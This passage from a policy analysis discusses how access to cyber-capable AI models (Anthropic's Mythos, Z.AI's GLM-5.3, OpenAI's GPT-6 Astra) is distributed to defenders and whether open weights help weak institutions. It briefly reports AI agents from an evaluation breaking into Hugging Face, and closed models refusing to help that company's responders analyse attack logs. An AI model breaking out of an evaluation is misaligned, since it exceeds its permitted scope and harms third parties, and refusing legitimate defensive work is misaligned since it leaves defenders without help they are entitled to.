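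Access was very uneven at first. TechCentral, a South African news site, reported on 23 April that five large American banks had, or reportedly had, the model. Several banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. In South Africa, Capitec, the largest retail bank by number of customers, had applied and was in direct talks with Anthropic, while most other big banks were still outside the programme. Standard Bank was relying on public information and its security suppliers.

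Capitec's chief executive still approved of the restriction. He thought attackers and defenders had usually received new tools at about the same time, but Anthropic had given defenders a lead. In May, TechCentral carried a report that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the board, had asked for the briefing. So the people known to have asked for help were the head of a large bank and a central bank governor. A small water utility would be much less likely to know that it should apply.

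In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care. 9to5Mac (2026) reported a new total of around 200 and, citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among the additions. Gadgets 360's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to 15 Countries, Brings Claude Mythos to India* (2026) names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. None of these is in Africa or Latin America, but they make up fewer than half of the countries in the expansion.

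The choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. Anthropic estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supply software that other organisations depend on, so a hospital in Malawi may benefit when a company in California repairs a program the hospital uses, though the hospital still has to install the repair. The supplier of a records system that only one small country uses would be unlikely to qualify on these grounds, even if every clinic there depended on the system.

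The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic now considers checking, disclosing and repairing flaws to be the bottleneck, and many partners also use the model to write patches. The June announcement does not give how many flaws partners had repaired or how many users had installed the repairs, and a reviewer would need both figures to estimate μ. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools. It thinks many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

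Early access can also end without warning. After Anthropic gave a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, the American government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on such a model for defence therefore depends on the American government as well as the developer.

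### GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time, publishing them after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, so Wagner is not a disinterested observer, but the precedent may still matter.

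Two weeks is enough to look for serious problems in a model, but hardly enough for defenders to use it. At the rates in the table above, an organisation with strong institutions would have a 9 per cent chance of being ready in time, and one with weak institutions would have a 2 per cent chance. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations, and they mention no requirement that defenders install anything first. Z.AI did publish a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which the projects' maintainers can work on.

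According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence's only restriction is that a company with revenue above $10 billion in twelve months must pass a security review by Z.AI before selling access to the model. This may affect a few large cloud companies, but it would not stop a criminal with a copy of the weights from misusing the model.

OpenAI instead divided access by function when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. In its launch announcement, the company said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. People in many countries can use the model for ordinary work while OpenAI keeps control of its most dangerous functions, but a legitimate defender outside the group gets the same refusal as an attacker. Developers cannot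 use this arrangement for models with open weights.

### Open weights as a defensive tool

Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen a society's resilience in ways that closed models cannot, because defenders can adapt the model to their own systems and respond without waiting for a foreign company. They add that this lowers overall risk only if defences spread and improve faster than the models and the people misusing them.

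An incident in July 2026 supports their case. AI agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Commey describes how Hugging Face's response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The team first tried commercial closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

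But Hugging Face's staff run AI models for a living. The incident shows that an open model can help skilled defenders whom closed models have refused to help, but it is weak evidence that one would help a hospital with one technician. No one compared the response with how it would have gone using another tool. Commey suggests two remedies that would not require a public release. A provider could have an emergency mode for identified responders, or critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines.

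For a weak defender, the model often costs less than the staff needed to act on its findings, and larger models also need expensive hardware. Glasswing's partners had difficulty keeping up with their own discoveries even though they include some of the best-equipped organisations in the world, which suggests that weaker defenders would struggle more.

Commey assumed that defenders and adversaries both need time to put a newly published model to use. In his baseline, immediate release with safeguards is better than a defender-first window only if defenders can use the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. That is plausible for a software company that can update its own product overnight, but much less so for a health ministry that has to ask a contractor to change anything.

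Open weights probably help mid-level organisations most, those with capable staff but no contacts at Anthropic or OpenAI. A national incident response team in a middle-income country could be in this position, as could the volunteers who maintain a widely used program. The suspension of Mythos 5 gives them a good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. The weakest organisations mostly benefit when someone more capable uses the model for them.

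### Paying for capacity where models arrive

If weak defenders gain little from access alone, a developer could pay for some of the work that must follow. The window formula suggests that this can help more than a longer delay. In the country with weak institutions, extending the window from one year to two raises the chance of success from 26 to 33 per cent. Keeping the window at one year and helping to cut the average deployment time from two years to one would raise it to 44 per cent.

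Published proposals are more modest. Özcan and colleagues want developers who favour openness to fund access to risky models for vetted researchers and to help communities adopt existing open models. They leave most other preparation to governments, including teams that monitor and respond to AI-related incidents. Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and installing the fixes, and that it is discussing with others how to do this for open-source software. Commey lists funding for patches and help with deployment among the available measures, and suggests tying early access to milestones such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not install them alone.

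Within a few months, a developer could pay maintainers to repair a program, contractors to update hospital servers, or a manufacturer to keep supporting an old system. Developing experienced investigators and independent courts takes longer, even with funding. A developer should therefore choose projects that can finish before similar models are widely available, and leave slower reforms to governments and long-term donors.

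Deciding who should pay is harder. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know where copies will go and may earn little from giving them away. A large fee for each release would favour rich companies with closed models, which already profit from restricting access. Defences also protect against every developer's models, so each developer has an incentive to wait for another to pay. A common fund would reduce this problem if companies contributed according to their revenue, and it could direct money to the countries where reviewers expect the most additional harm.

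A fund would also keep some distance between the companies and the governments they help. A health ministry that relies on a developer's money might hesitate to report that the developer's model had made attacks worse. An independent body should therefore choose the projects and check the results. Commey recommends reviewing a release decision if promised protections are not put in place. The developer of a closed model could then restrict its most dangerous functions for longer, but for an open-weight model the protections have to be checked before publication.
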